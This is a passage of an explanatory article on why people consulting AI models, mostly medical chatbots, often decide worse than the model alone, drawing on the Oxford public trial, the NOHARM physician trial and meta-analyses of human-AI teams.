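# Why people advised by an AI model often do worse than the model alone

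## What it means for a person and a model to do worse than the model alone

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do very well when given a complete written case and a question about it. People seeking advice about a headache, a pension or a struggling business instead describe their own situation, read the reply, perhaps ask a follow-up question, and then decide what to do. Researchers have compared the two uses on the same cases, mostly medical ones, and found that people who consult a model often make worse decisions than the model does alone, and sometimes do no better than people without it.

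In a University of Oxford trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to act as though they were the patient in a medical case, and let some of them consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In one case, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache, his neck is stiff and light bothers him. He needs emergency care because he may have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Two participants typed nearly the same message about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised emergency care. The other left that out, and GPT-4o advised lying down in a dark room. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o the full text of the trial's ten cases, it named at least one relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers.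 Bean and colleagues present the two conversations as an example of how unevenly models respond to similar messages, so the missing detail may not fully explain the different advice.

### The scores and the team gap

Claims about this subject usually compare two of four scores, and it matters which two. The first is the score of a person alone, who answers from what they already know. The second is the score of a person with their usual sources, who may also search the web or ask a relative. Trials often use such people as the control group, which faces the same case without the assigned model. In the Oxford trial, most of the control group had outside help, from a search engine or a website they trusted. The third is the score of the model alone, which receives the complete written case and answers the test question itself. The fourth is the score of the assisted user, who consults the model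 and then gives their own answer.

The team gap is the model-alone score minus the assisted users' score on the same cases. It depends heavily on the question. The Oxford participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a disposition, meaning a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. Their users managed less than 34.5% and 44.2%, no better than the control group on either question. The gap was more than 60 percentage points for conditions and about 12 for dispositions, from the same conversations.

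### Two standards for a team

A person and a model can succeed as a team in two senses. They can beat the unaided person, or they can beat the better of the two members, whichever that is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first result human augmentation and the second human-AI synergy. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, write the second condition as a formula. If L is the average error over a set of cases, the team must achieve

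L(team) < min( L(person), L(model) ).

An invented example with 20 cases shows how a team can pass the first test and fail the second.

| Who gets the case right when working alone | Cases | Person alone | Model alone | Assisted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Only the model | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Only the person | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | 20 | 8 | 17 | 12 |

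The person gets 8 cases right alone and 12 with the model's help, but the model alone gets 17. The team gap is therefore five cases, or 25 percentage points. The rows show that the assisted person corrects one of the model's errors but gets six cases wrong that the model alone gets right.

Hemmer and colleagues give a made-up example in which the team passes both tests. The AI alone gets 13 of 25 cases wrong, the person alone gets 15 wrong, and the team gets 9 wrong. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains three correct answers from the person and three that neither could reach separately, but it loses two that the AI had right.

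A team with a positive team gap always fails the second standard. A team can also fail it without a positive gap, if it does better than the model but worse than the person alone.

People confuse the two standards even in print. In 2009 Charles Friedman proposed a "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics, the field that studies information and computing in medicine. It holds that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted, which is the first standard. Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, restate it in that form and propose an extension, that a health system that keeps improving how people and AI work together will outperform humans or AI alone, which is the second standard. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a piece in BMJ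 Digital Health & AI, gives the original theorem as the claim that human and computer together outperform either alone, and treats studies in which AI beats assisted people as evidence against it. Those studies are evidence against the second standard only, because a user who goes from 8 right to 12 with the model's help supports Friedman's theorem, whatever the model scores alone.

### Why copying the model's answer is not enough

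A user who sees the model's answer and copies it every time would score the same as the model, which is 17 out of 20 in the invented example. If users score 12, they appear to have rejected correct answers from the model.

That reasoning assumes that the answer on the screen is the one the model would give to the full case. In an advice task it may well not be, because someone has to describe the case to the model, and the user may not know which facts matter. If a student describing a headache leaves out that it came on suddenly, the model answers as if the headache were milder, and he makes the same mistake if he copies the answer. Input loss is the part of the team gap that arises because the model never receives facts it needs.

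The rest is output loss, in which the model gives correct advice and the user does not use it. Users could avoid this by copying the model's answer if each conversation produced only one. But in the Oxford trial, the models typically suggested more than one possible condition, and most of the suggestions were wrong. Users had to choose among them without the medical knowledge to choose well.

People find it hard to choose between their own judgment and the AI's even when the AI has all the information about a case. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In one task, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. This last group would have scored four percentage points higher by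 always accepting the prediction. In another task, people classified pictures of birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Comparing the review and bird tasks can't test this, because they differ in too many other ways. If the hypothesis is right, people who ask an AI for advice will often be bad at judging when to overrule it, since people tend to ask for advice on matters they don't understand.

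### When the model alone is a real alternative

When a person and a model do worse together than the model alone, whether that is a reason to remove the person depends on who would then write the case for the model. A physician's patient already has a chart. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses a test built from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a written question and a specialist answers from the patient's record without seeing the patient. Physicians with an AI assistant beat physicians without one but scored below leading models alone. A clinic could send the same text to a model, so this result bears on a choice the clinic could make. Even these records needed some clarifying details, which the researchers added to make sure the cases could be interpreted.

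In the Oxford trial, three doctors wrote the cases together and revised each one until they agreed that the right disposition was unambiguous to a trained professional. They included every fact that mattered, along with irrelevant details that the model had to sort out. The model-alone score is in effect the score of a model plus three doctors who knew what belonged in the description. Members of the public, like the student in the cinema, don't have doctors to write the description for them.

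For the public, how the model performs alone indicates how much correct advice it could give if it had the facts, and so how much a better conversation might gain. For someone deciding whether to use the assistant, the useful comparison is with the control group, since the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or no help. An assistant with a team gap of 30 points could still be the best help available, but one with no gap could be worthless if the model itself is poor.

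### What happens in other tasks

Teams of a person and an AI also commonly do worse than their better member outside medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people and AI did alone and together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 effects to compare. To put the results on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

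On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The invented team above showed the same pattern.

When participants chose among a fixed set of options, the team did worse than its better member by an average of 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the team did better by an average of 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 effects and could be chance, but the difference between decision tasks and creation tasks was statistically significant. Which member was stronger made an even larger difference. The team beat people alone by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. Medical advice tasks resemble the cases with losses in both respects, because they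 usually end in a choice among a few options and the user is often the weaker member.

In experiments like the hotel review study, the AI receives the case directly, so there is no input loss and the whole shortfall comes from what people do with the AI's output. In an advice task, the team can also fail earlier, because someone typing symptoms into a chatbot can leave out details the model needs to answer correctly.

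Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was also older and non-generative. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it had 1,955 effects from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The shortfall is based on only 171 effects from 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Newer models have not eliminated the shortfall, but its larger size than in the 2024 analysis is not good evidence that the problem is getting worse.

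The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated. In both analyses, small experiments tended to report larger gains than big ones, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Reviews confined to medicine reach similar conclusions on the second standard. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, concludes that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone.

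A serious objection to a pessimistic reading of these averages is that most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials without practice, and only 10 of the papers had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With that feedback, the average effect relative to the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.12, and without it −0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study deliberately varied feedback, so the evidence is tentative. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

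Berger and colleagues may well be right that the literature understates how well practised teams can do. A radiographer who reads scans with the same system every day could learn its weaknesses. Someone who asks a model about a frightening headache may do so only once, and may never learn whether the advice was right.

Teams can also meet the second standard if nobody has to decide when to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues note that gains over both members are well documented when researchers collect human and AI judgments separately and combine them statistically. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes one such study, with over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 vignettes, which are cases somebody had already written up for people and models to judge. Mixed groups of people and AI systems diagnosed these cases more accurately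 than either did alone, because the two make different errors, which partly cancel out.

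## The Oxford trial with the public, and where the correct advice was lost

The Oxford trial gave the same ten cases to people using a model, people using their usual sources, and the models alone. The researchers published every conversation, so anyone can trace a correct suggestion from the model's reply to the user's final answer and see roughly where it was lost.

### How the trial worked

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between 21 August and 14 October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, each balanced to resemble the national population. In three of the groups, 340 people used GPT-4o, 343 used Meta's open model Llama 3, and 314 used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. These participants did not know which model they had. They had to consult it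 at least once per case and could continue for as long as they liked. The other 301 people were the control group and used their ordinary sources, often the National Health Service website.

Each participant got at most two vignettes, picked at random from the ten, and recruitment continued until every group had given 600 responses. The illnesses ranged from a cold, hay fever and tinnitus to gallstones, kidney stones, anaemia, ulcerative colitis, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and the brain haemorrhage of the student in the cinema. Every vignette addressed the reader as "you" and gave the symptoms, then some details of daily life, then the medical history.

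Participants answered two questions about each case. For the disposition, they chose among self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. An answer was right only if it matched the choice of the three doctors who wrote the case, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. If the doctors had chosen an ambulance, choosing the emergency department was marked wrong, just as choosing self-care was.

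For the second question, participants listed all the medical conditions they considered relevant to their decision. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that might explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key. A response was correct if at least one of its conditions appeared in the key, even if the others were wrong. A program matched responses to the key, allowing for small misspellings. When the researchers scored 200 responses by hand, they found that the program had rejected two correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

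Naming a relevant condition is easier than making a diagnosis. The answer key for the student's headache includes cluster headache and meningitis as well as the haemorrhage, so a participant could get credit for this case without considering a haemorrhage. Press reports that the models "diagnosed" about 94% of the cases overstate what the trial measured.

To get the model-alone scores, the researchers gave each model the full text of a vignette with the same two questions, one at a time, and collected 60 answers per case. They registered the plan for the human trial in advance but added this comparison afterwards.

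### What people scored with and without a model

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The paper's abstract says that the assisted users did no better than the control group on either question. This understates how poorly they did at naming conditions. Users of all three models did significantly worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that the control group succeeded 76% more often. If a third of the model users named a relevant condition, their odds were 0.5, and the control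 group's odds were 1.76 times that, or 0.88, which is a success rate of about 47%. The control group was also 1.57 times more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the four doctors had marked as red flags.

No model's users differed significantly from the control group in the dispositions they chose. Across the trial, 43% of choices were right, about twice the rate of guessing, and people in every group tended to choose too low a level of care. GPT-4o's users leaned slightly towards more urgent care than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance after allowing for the three comparisons. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that chatbots send more or fewer people to hospital than a web search does.

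Three published comments differ on how bad this is. The most accurate is by a GP who co-wrote the trial, who says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that chatbot users were less likely to identify the condition and no better at choosing where to seek care. Bean and colleagues go too far when they conclude on their group's website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment, because patients act on the level of care, and the groups did equally well at choosing it. Lumley (2026), a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, wrote in *Medical chatbots* that the bots were no worse than unaided lay people, and no better. He overlooks that chatbot users did worse at identifying conditions, and most of his "unaided" people had a search engine.

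The senior author, Adam Mahdi, told Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That fits the first column of the table much better than the second, since the models alone chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time, even though they had been given every relevant fact. A user who passed on every fact and copied the answer would therefore often have chosen the wrong level of care too. For Llama 3, the difference on this measure between the model alone and its users was small enough to be chance. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, offered an explanation for the models' errors in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. She said models learn mostly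 from textbooks and case reports and get much less exposure to the judgment doctors build through experience.

GPT-4o's users do not seem to have noticed how little the model helped them. Bean and colleagues asked all participants afterwards how confident they were in their choices and whether they would recommend language models to family or friends. People who had used GPT-4o were about as confident as the control group and more willing to recommend language models for medical questions. Command R+'s users were less confident than the control group.

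Dropouts probably don't explain the results. Of the 493 people who dropped out, 392 left during the opening survey, before seeing a case. Each of the four groups lost between 20 and 30 of the other 101. The researchers also replaced 98 people in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups because the model failed to reply to them.

### Following a relevant condition through the conversation

Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the name of every condition the models mentioned in the 1,800 conversations, and checked the names against the doctors' key. This measures how often the models named a correct condition while talking with users, a stage between the model's answer alone and the user's final answer.

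| Model | Alone, with the full case | In the conversation | In the user's final answer | First drop (points) | Second drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 29.0 | over 31.2 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 32.2 | over 32.5 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 17.6 | over 38.7 |

With GPT-4o and Llama 3, about as much correct advice was lost before the model named a relevant condition as after. Command R+ was the weakest of the three alone, yet it mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations. This lead may be chance, because the margin of error on each model's share is about six percentage points, and it did not help Command R+'s users. They named between 0.34 and 0.43 relevant conditions per response on average, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o's users and 0.55 to 0.67 for the control group.

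Each drop is the fall in the number of responses that contain a relevant condition from one stage to the next. It doesn't measure how many more users would have been right without one of the two problems, so calling the first drop the input loss and the second the output loss could mislead.

Some of the failures in the first drop were not caused by missing facts. The model alone was asked directly to name every relevant condition, whereas users often asked something else, such as whether stress could be the cause. A model can answer that without naming any condition in the answer key. The models also misread some messages.

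The second drop is a net figure. Write M for "the model mentioned a relevant condition" and F for "the user's final answer contains one". Then

P(M) − P(F) = P(M and not F) − P(F and not M).

The last term covers users who named a relevant condition that the model never mentioned, perhaps because they already knew it. Each of these users cancels out one who received a correct suggestion and left it out, so users left out GPT-4o's correct suggestions in at least 31% of conversations.

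The success rates of the two stages also multiply, so the gain from improving one depends on how well the other works. Suppose that exactly 34.5% of GPT-4o's users named a relevant condition, and that all of them got it from the model. The model mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, so users would have taken up 53% of those suggestions (34.5 divided by 65.7). If the model had mentioned a relevant condition as often as it did with the full case, and users had still taken up 53%, the final score would have been about 50%, a gain of 15 points. If the model had done no better but users had taken up every relevant suggestion, the score would have been 66%, a gain of 31 points. Making both improvements would gain 60 points, compared with 46 for the two separate gains added together.

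Even the 53% might not be constant. A model that knows the whole case may state its conclusion more firmly, making users more likely to accept it. People who describe their symptoms well may also be better at picking the right suggestion. To separate the two losses, researchers would have to randomly assign which users' models receive the full facts.

The length of the lists causes a further problem, because a longer list is likelier to contain one relevant condition. In the conversations the models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. The paper's main text gives no such count for the models alone. If each suggestion independently had a 34% chance of being relevant, a list of k conditions would contain at least one with probability

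1 − 0.66^k.

That comes to 34% for one condition, 71% for three and 95% for seven. For 2.21 conditions the formula gives 60%, not far below the 66% to 73% that the models achieved in conversation, so it works as a rough guide. A model could therefore approach its model-alone score simply by listing seven conditions, without judging the case any better than it did in conversation. The models may not have done this, but without knowing how many conditions they listed when tested alone, we can't attribute the whole of the first drop to information that users failed to pass on.

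The length of the list may also help explain the second drop. Users named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of these were relevant, only slightly more than the 34.0% of the suggestions they had seen. Someone who keeps 1.33 out of 2.21 suggestions at random keeps any one of them about 60% of the time. For GPT-4o, that would reduce 65.7% to about 40%, most of the way to the actual result. This crude estimate from averages suggests that many users were shortening a list without knowing which entries to keep, more than rejecting a clear recommendation. Wrong entries were not penalized, so a participant who copied every suggestion would have been marked correct whenever one of them was relevant. Copying the whole list would do little for real patients, because they would still have to decide whether to go to hospital.

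Dispositions avoid the problem because people and models both choose one of five levels of care. The average gap there is about 12 points, but this may be an underestimate. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a study of how researchers test health chatbots, found that forcing a model to answer with one of four letters caused errors in some cases. Bean and colleagues also made the models choose from fixed options. If that format lowered the models' scores, the real gap is larger. Bean and colleagues traced only conditions through the conversations, so the trial does not show how often a model recommended the right level of care and the user chose another.

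### What users left out and what the models got wrong

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the trial's conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and case. In 16 of the 30, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in answer to the model's questions, but in the other 9 the user never did. Because the sample is small, the share of incomplete first messages in the whole trial could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

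In one of the gallstones conversations, a user told Command R+ about stomach pains but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The Star reports that the model suggested indigestion. The same article attributes about half of the chatbots' mistakes to user error, but the sample of transcripts can't support that. The 16 conversations were counted because the user's first message was incomplete, whether or not they ended in a mistake, and in 7 of them the user later gave more information.

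Whether an incomplete description is the user's error at all is also debatable. Lumley points out that doctors, like statisticians, lawyers and plumbers, have to learn what to ask people who don't know the field. Bean similarly told the New York Times that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the trial as evidence that most tests of medical models begin after the hard part, which is turning a patient's own story into a case that is ready for someone to judge. It calls the distance between the two the "preformulation gap" and notes that medicine has long relied on history-taking to close it.

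The user whom GPT-4o told to rest in a dark room had mentioned a stiff neck but not that the headache came on suddenly. Lumley counts both as signs of a very serious event. The stiff neck was a good reason to ask how the headache began, but GPT-4o instead suggested a migraine or a tension headache.

The messages differed in more than the sudden onset. The user who got the right advice also called it the worst headache ever and asked what action to take. We can't tell from two conversations which of these words changed the answer, or whether GPT-4o would have repeated its first answer if the same user had asked again. To find out, someone would have to change one phrase at a time and send each version many times.

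The models also made mistakes when the user had done nothing wrong. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct answer and then added incorrect ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. A user who spots an error like that may reasonably stop trusting the rest of the advice.

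Some users' habits made it harder for them to benefit from the model's advice. Several asked mainly closed questions, which narrowed what the model could say. Two seem to have judged the advice by how it was delivered, and one of them explained that the AI had seemed pretty confident. Another apparently held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them later, which left the model with less information than it needed. A few users turned around conversations that had started badly. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, for example, its user corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

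The conversations are public, so other researchers can reread them. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) took the longest conversations from two of the cases and had two people rate the models' communication on a scale designed for doctors. The raters sometimes disagreed, as when a model failed to respond and one took it for a technical fault and the other for hostility. Long conversations are also an unusual sample for studying lost information, because their users had more chances than most to fill in what was missing.

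All of these users were pretending to be ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates AI in medicine, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than the participants did. A person in pain knows things that no vignette contains and has a strong reason to be thorough. But the participants had just read a description in which doctors had included every fact that mattered, while real patients have to work out which sensations are worth reporting. Real patients may also be frightened, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't account for this.

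Real conversations contain the same kinds of gap. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 conversations in which people had asked chatbots about health, and found incomplete context and leading questions that invite the model to agree. The conversations contain 25,000 user messages, a little over two each, so the model usually has little chance to ask about what is missing. But nobody knows the right answers to these people's questions, so the collection can't show how much correct advice they lost.

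Low pay is another reason for doubt. Participants in the Oxford trial earned £2.25 for two cases and the accompanying surveys, and someone in a hurry will type a short message and skim the reply. The control group earned the same, so pay alone does not obviously explain why it did better. But low pay might have hurt the model groups more, because describing a case to a chatbot takes more typing than searching for two symptoms. It could also have widened the performance gap between the models alone and their users, since a model works through the whole vignette regardless of pay.

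### When the model receives the whole case

A trial in Germany ruled out input loss, because participants never had to describe the case to the system. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed people a vignette and asked them to choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then showed each person a ready-made answer about that vignette, from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and let them choose again. For ChatGPT, the researchers had pasted the entire vignette into a standard request for advice. For Ada, three of them had entered the symptoms separately, and they used the result that most of them got.

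The 27 vignettes came from real patients, who had written down their symptoms while deciding whether to seek care. The researchers recruited 600 people without professional medical training through Prolific in March 2024. The Ada group had 301 participants and the ChatGPT group had 299. The article's text misprints the second number as 209, but its table of participants has the correct figure.

| Share of correct choices | Before advice | After advice |
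|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all cases | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada, all cases | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT, self-care cases | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Ada, self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% |

People who saw ChatGPT's answer were no more accurate than before, while people who saw Ada's improved by 11 points. Ada solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, so its users closed about two thirds of the gap between their first score and Ada's. The public can evidently make good use of some forms of medical advice, even when it comes from a conversation they took no part in.

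ChatGPT's flat result is harder to interpret because the overall score combines changes in opposite directions. People became less likely to recognise that a problem needed no doctor, but the share of emergencies they got right rose from 68.2% to 90.9%. So few cases were emergencies that this rise could be chance. Most people (83%) kept their first answer. Of the rest, 39 moved to more urgent care and 11 to less urgent care. Some of them may have followed overly cautious advice, which would be a fault in the advice and not output loss. Kopka and colleagues don't give ChatGPT's own score on these vignettes, so one can't calculate a team gap for it.

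The article also reports a direct measure of how often people took up correct advice, but its numbers can't be right. It says 63 out of 170 people in the Ada group switched to the correct answer after a wrong first choice, but only about 141 people in that group chose wrongly at first. For ChatGPT, it gives 38 out of 52 as 57%, which is actually 73%. The figures for accuracy before and after advice don't have this problem.

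Interviews with 24 other people, who thought aloud while using one of the two systems, suggest why the answers had different effects. Some liked that Ada gave a probability for each possible condition, such as how many out of 100 people with the same symptoms have it, and missed this in ChatGPT. One complained that ChatGPT gave general advice and ignored details already provided. Others felt overwhelmed by the range of very different possible causes and decided to see a doctor quickly. One participant had been fairly sure that a problem was not urgent until ChatGPT began its list with the worst diagnoses. The interviewees were friends, relatives and acquaintances of the researchers, so their reactions are more useful as explanations to test than as evidence of what users in general think.

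The German trial differs from the Oxford one in ways that affect the comparison. Its participants had three options instead of five, earned a small bonus for a correct final answer and could not ask the system anything. It also had no group that chose twice without advice. But participants were randomly assigned to see Ada or ChatGPT, so the difference between the two groups is solid evidence that the source and form of an answer matter even when the system has received the whole case.

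### Whether newer models would change the result

The models in the Oxford trial are now old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the version of GPT-4o that the participants used, and that its newer models answer health questions significantly better. Bean and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote that newer and more specialised models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether real users will benefit or whether the gap will only become more visible.

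That reply covers two different outcomes, since the gap can widen even when users make better decisions than before. Suppose a new model alone chose the right disposition 90% of the time instead of 56%, and its users improved from 44% to 60%. The gap would grow from 12 points to 30.

Given the full cases, models have more room to improve on dispositions than on conditions. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of their answers, so more medical knowledge could add at most about five points. To help users name the right condition more often, a newer model would mainly have to ask for missing facts and make its conclusion easier to pick out. The cases were all common illnesses, though, and greater medical knowledge might matter more for rare ones.

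The co-author writing for Gavi answers that studies of newer systems for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, suggest that the same problems remain. Part of that evidence is disputed. One widely reported test found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in vignettes written by clinicians. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* challenges that result, reporting that accuracy rose by 6.4 points when models received the cases in a more natural form. It concludes only that a test's format changes how a model behaves, not that natural conversation solves the problem. In tests like these, whoever wrote the prompt has already selected the facts, so neither side has measured what happens when patients choose which facts to give.

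Benchmarks won't settle the matter either, because neither exam questions nor simulated users predicted how the Oxford participants would do. The most relevant evidence of change comes from OpenAI, which told the New York Times that, by its own count, ChatGPT has become about six times more likely to ask the user something before or after it answers. If GPT-4o rarely asked questions, ChatGPT may still not ask them very often. The figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT asks the right questions, such as how suddenly a headache began.

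## Physicians as users, and advice on money and business

Physicians should lose less of a model's advice than members of the public do. They know which facts matter, they can often copy the patient's record straight into the chat, and their training helps them spot a bad suggestion. In most recent trials, physicians did better with a language model than without one, unlike the Oxford participants. But in the largest of these trials, physicians with a model still scored below leading models alone. In a smaller trial, physicians received exact instructions for working with the model, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

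### The NOHARM trial

The 2026 version of the NOHARM study includes a randomized trial of 101 fully trained generalist physicians from across the US. Wu and colleagues gave each physician six of the study's 100 cases and asked for a plan, in their own words, for managing each patient. For two cases, the physicians could not use AI. For two others, they could chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest model available at the time when prompted to give complete recommendations. For the remaining two, they could use anything they liked, including other chatbots and AI products made for clinicians. The order of the three conditions varied so that practice would not favour one of them.

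A management plan has no single right answer, so the researchers scored its parts. For each case, three physicians had rated a long list of possible actions, 4,249 in all, on a scale from 1 to 9 according to how far the expected benefit outweighed the expected harm. A plan lost points for leaving out an action rated 7 or higher and for including one rated 3 or lower. A severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate error 8 times as much. The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of the plan's recommendations that were right, with recall, the share of the needed actions that the plan contained:

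F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A language model did the marking. It agreed with physicians' own marking about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Even with AI, the physicians scored lower than the most advanced models did alone on the same 100 cases.

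One reason is that many physicians made little use of the assistant. The analysis of the chats covers 222 responses from 72 physicians, so 29 of the 101 apparently never sent GPT-5.4 a message. Wu and colleagues found a larger difference between responses where the physician used AI and those where they didn't than between the assigned conditions. That comparison probably overstates the AI's benefit, because physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more thorough to begin with.

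The physicians who did use GPT-5.4 sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average. Those who sent more messages did not write better plans (the correlation was −0.08, which could be chance). Physicians may have sent more messages about the cases they found hardest, which would hide a benefit. Still, the trial provides no evidence that longer conversations alone would close the gap.

In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended something appropriate that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians also included some appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not mentioned. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated how the plans would have scored if every physician had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's own advice in those chats.

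This calculation adds the bad suggestions as well as the good ones, so it assumes no judgment by the physicians. But *Independent benchmark* (2026), a press release from AMBOSS, says that physicians would have improved if they had applied the *appropriate* recommendations, which would have required them to tell good suggestions from bad ones. AMBOSS's clinical search system topped the benchmark with an F1 of 86.15%.

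A hypothetical case shows how such a crude rule can work better. Suppose a patient needs ten equally important actions. The physician and the model agree on four of them, and each also recommends one harmful action.

| | Needed actions included | Harmful actions included | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's plan | 5 of 10 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Model's recommendations | 6 of 10 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Everything from both | 7 of 10 | 2 | 0.74 |

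The combined plan contains both harmful actions but still scores best because it omits less. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems alone on NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

The calculation has two limits. First, the physicians who rated the actions considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or the burden on a clinic, so a plan that includes everything looks better on this benchmark than it would in a busy practice. Second, the combined plans beat GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it, but the paper does not report that they would have beaten the harder standard of models given the whole case and a prompt asking for completeness.

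Part of the gap may also come from what physicians leave out of their written plans. Wu and colleagues found that their automatic marker often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians may not have seen as part of the task even though the instructions asked for them. A physician might have read GPT-5.4's advice to tell the patient when to come back, agreed with it, and thought it too obvious to write down. The trial would have counted this as good advice lost, though the patient would probably have received it.

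### The earlier trials with GPT-4

Concern about this gap among physicians goes back to a smaller trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It gave 50 physicians, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their ordinary reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

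The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It beat the physicians working without it by an estimated 16 percentage points, but the trial was too small to measure that advantage precisely, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

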